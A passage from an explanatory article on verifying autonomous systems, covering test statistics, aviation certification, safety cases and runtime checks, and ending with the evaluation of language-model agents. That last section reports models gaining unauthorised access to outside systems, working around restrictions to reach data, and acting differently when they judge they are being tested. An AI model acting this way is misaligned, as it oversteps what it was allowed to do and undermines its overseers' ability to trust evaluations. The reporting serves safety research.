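Testing many policies also makes it more likely that one passes by luck. Suppose a design process produces 100 policies, each with a true failure rate of one in a thousand, and the team accepts any policy that completes 3,000 runs without a failure. Each policy has a 5% chance of passing, but there is a 99% chance that at least one will pass. The team should therefore run a fresh test on the policy it has chosen.

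The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble those in actual use. If a team makes 100 approaches on each of 30 days, and the weather determines whether the vehicle crashes, the team has closer to 30 trials than 3,000, and the bound would be about 10%. If all 30 days were dry, the tests provide no evidence about rain. Deployment can also change the conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that other drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles once they get used to them.

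Independence matters for backup systems too. If a camera and a radar each miss an obstacle once in a thousand approaches, and their failures are independent, both will miss it once in a million. But if heavy spray blinds both on one approach in 10,000, both will miss it about a hundred times as often.

### How aviation combines proof with other evidence

Aviation rules require that any failure condition that could destroy a large aircraft occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take one aircraft about 340,000 years. Regulators instead rely on backup systems, component tests, and evidence about how the designers worked. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, designers trace requirements to the code and test the code against them. For the most critical software, they must also show that the tests exercise each condition that affects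 a decision in the code. A supplement, DO-333, lets formal proofs replace some of the tests.

Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. The network's program performs nearly the same multiplications for every input, so a single test can run almost all the code and still leave most gaps and speeds untested.

In 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace published a joint report on using formal methods to help fill this gap. Their example was a network that estimates a bearing's remaining working life. One property was stability, meaning that a small change in a sensor reading should cause only a small change in the estimate. Another was monotonicity, which here means that signs of more wear should never increase the estimate. Both properties concern single decisions, so proving them would provide some of the evidence needed about the network, but its effect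 on the aircraft would have to be analysed separately.

Under EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning, designers must provide much more than a proof. They have to define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that their data represent those conditions. They must also provide evidence that the trained model performs well on new data, stays stable when its inputs vary, and keeps its properties once installed on the aircraft's hardware. The guidance covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work with them, and leaves reinforcement learning for later.

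The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been drafting a joint standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, for models that stop learning before use. It covers development from requirements and data through training to the installed system, and describes the evidence to collect at each stage. Much of this guidance may not yet fit reinforcement learning, even though the finished policy is as static as any other network.

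### Building a safety case

A safety case brings the evidence together to support a claim about a particular use, such as the claim that the vehicle will hit a fixed obstacle in fewer than one in a million approaches on dry roads. An argument divides this claim into smaller ones until each has direct evidence. The proof shows that the vehicle can crash only if at least one of the proof's assumptions fails, so the remaining claims concern those assumptions.

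| Claim | Evidence | Permitted failures per million approaches |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle is running the policy that was proved | A fingerprint check at every start | 0.1 |
| The brakes deliver at least 5 metres per second squared on a dry road | Tests of new and worn brakes | 0.3 |
| The sensor does not overstate the gap | Comparison with measured distances | 0.3 |
| The vehicle never mistakes a wet road for a dry one | Tests of the wet-road detector | 0.3 |

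The chance that at least one assumption fails is at most the sum of the separate chances, which here is one in a million. This is true even if the failures are related, so the engineers do not have to show independence. The risk of a crash is lower than this sum, because a weak brake or a bad reading does not always cause one.

Dividing the claim makes it easier to test. By the 3/n rule, the figure for the brakes requires 10 million trials without a failure. Thirty test rigs, each running one trial every ten seconds, could complete them in just over a month, whereas testing a million-approach claim about the whole vehicle would take years on real roads. The rigs must still reproduce the heat, wear and dirt that brakes encounter in use.

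Dickson raises a practical difficulty with the first claim. Even if a proof is valid, a buyer may be unable to tell whether their machine matches the one in the proof. A fingerprint identifies the policy file, but people also have to inspect the brakes, the sensor and the chip, and repeat the inspections as the parts age.

People preparing a safety case can end up just collecting favourable evidence. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because people assumed that an aircraft with a long record was safe anyway. A reviewer with no stake in the vehicle's launch should check the figures in the table and also look for missing claims, such as one about moving obstacles.

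### Checking assumptions during a drive

Some assumptions can fail after deployment, so the vehicle needs to check them while it drives. It can compare each observation with the environment model's prediction. For example, suppose the model predicts that one second of braking will slow the vehicle from 20 metres per second to 15. If the measured speed is 17, the vehicle decelerated at only 3 metres per second squared instead of the predicted 5.

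In the wet-road example, this warning comes too late. After that first second of braking, the vehicle is 22.5 metres from the obstacle, travelling at 17 metres per second, and needs about 48 metres to stop. It should therefore test the road earlier, perhaps by braking briefly while the way ahead is clear, or use a rain sensor.

The vehicle also needs a safe response to a wet road, and a simple one is to limit its speed to 8 metres per second. At that speed, the rule for a deceleration of 3 requires braking at 8 + 64/6, or about 18.7 metres, and the repaired tree already brakes at 20. The tree is therefore safe on the wet road up to 8 metres per second, and the earlier proof for decelerations of at least 3 applies. Slowing down from 20 metres per second takes four seconds and 56 metres, so the warning must come well before that. If a wet patch begins just before the obstacle, checking the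 road under the wheels will detect it too late.

A line of code that overrides a network's choice, as described earlier, is a simple form of shielding. Marzari and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated shielding mainly on small problems with a limited number of discrete states. A shield also depends on its own model of the environment. If it calculates the stopping distance from a deceleration of 5, it will allow the decision that leads to the wet-road crash.

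### What to check again after a change

Dividing the proof into parts also limits how much work a later change creates.

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| Engineers retrain the network | Whether the new network obeys the braking rule |
| The manufacturer fits weaker brakes | The environment model, the braking rule and every proof that uses them |
| The vehicle gets a new distance sensor | How far its readings can differ from the true gap |
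| The manufacturer changes the chip or a software library | Rounding, timing and the compiled program |
| The owner gets a new comfort setting | Every property, with the setting on and off |
| The operator extends the service to icy roads | The range of decelerations and the safety case's main claim |

Retraining is easy to handle here because the whole-run argument requires only that the policy obey the braking rule. If the proof had covered four seconds of driving by one particular network, the engineers would have to redo it after each retraining.

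The most dangerous change may be one that no engineer planned. Tyres wear down, cities alter their roads, and other drivers get used to the vehicle. A team can schedule repeat measurements and specify in advance which results will suspend the service, such as a deceleration below 5 in a test stop on a dry road.

### Assessing language-model agents

No one can write a complete environment model for a large language model that acts as an agent, or prove that its every action is harmless. Developers instead rely on tests, called evaluations, and on restrictions on use. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that calling a model safer than its predecessor means it scored better on a particular set of evaluations. Such a claim can therefore be no more reliable than those evaluations.

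Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, shows some of what developers examine before a release. Anthropic tested whether the model could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or automate AI research, and how it responded to requests covered by the usage policy. The research organisation METR also tested its ability to do AI research. Anthropic released the more restricted version generally and gave only vetted users direct access to the other. The decision applied to the model together with its safeguards and users, much as a vehicle might be approved only for dry roads.

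In the same system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (the model acting against its developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". It did so because incidents in cybersecurity tests had left it more uncertain. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. In four cases, a model gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The testers were wrong about the environment, as the engineers were about the wet road.

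Searching the records was also difficult. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but left out some transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. That is reassuring, but the size of the search does not show how often it would miss an incident. Anthropic could estimate the detection rate by planting known examples among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

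Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions to reach data. Anthropic judged the effects minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic also stopped giving models live web access in internal evaluations. This prevents harm during tests but may make them less like real use.

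A deeper problem is that a static policy can pass every test and still fail in use if the inputs in the two settings differ in a way that affects its actions. For example, a vehicle's camera policy might brake only when the image contains the painted markings of the test track. No number of runs on the track would expose this fault, but a proof that covered every possible image would.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum user cheema (2026) discusses results from the system card for the later Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge model examined readings of Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits. It classified 43% of transcripts as cases where Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that the card gives little indication of whether the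 model behaved better or worse as a result.

Other results suggest that it could be either. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum user peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and this comparison used one task, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

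By contrast, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied made the right decision less often in evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. The tasks were long, and in each the agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. This may explain why the line in peralice's experiment had such an effect, since that line mentioned the agent's behaviour as well as the benchmark.

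Developers therefore cannot correct test scores by subtracting a fixed amount. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has begun directly tracking the difference between evaluations and real use, which should show how much developers can rely on each test. Even perfectly realistic tests would be limited by the number of trials. After 30,000 independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is one in 10,000, which would still allow 100,000 failures in a billion uses.
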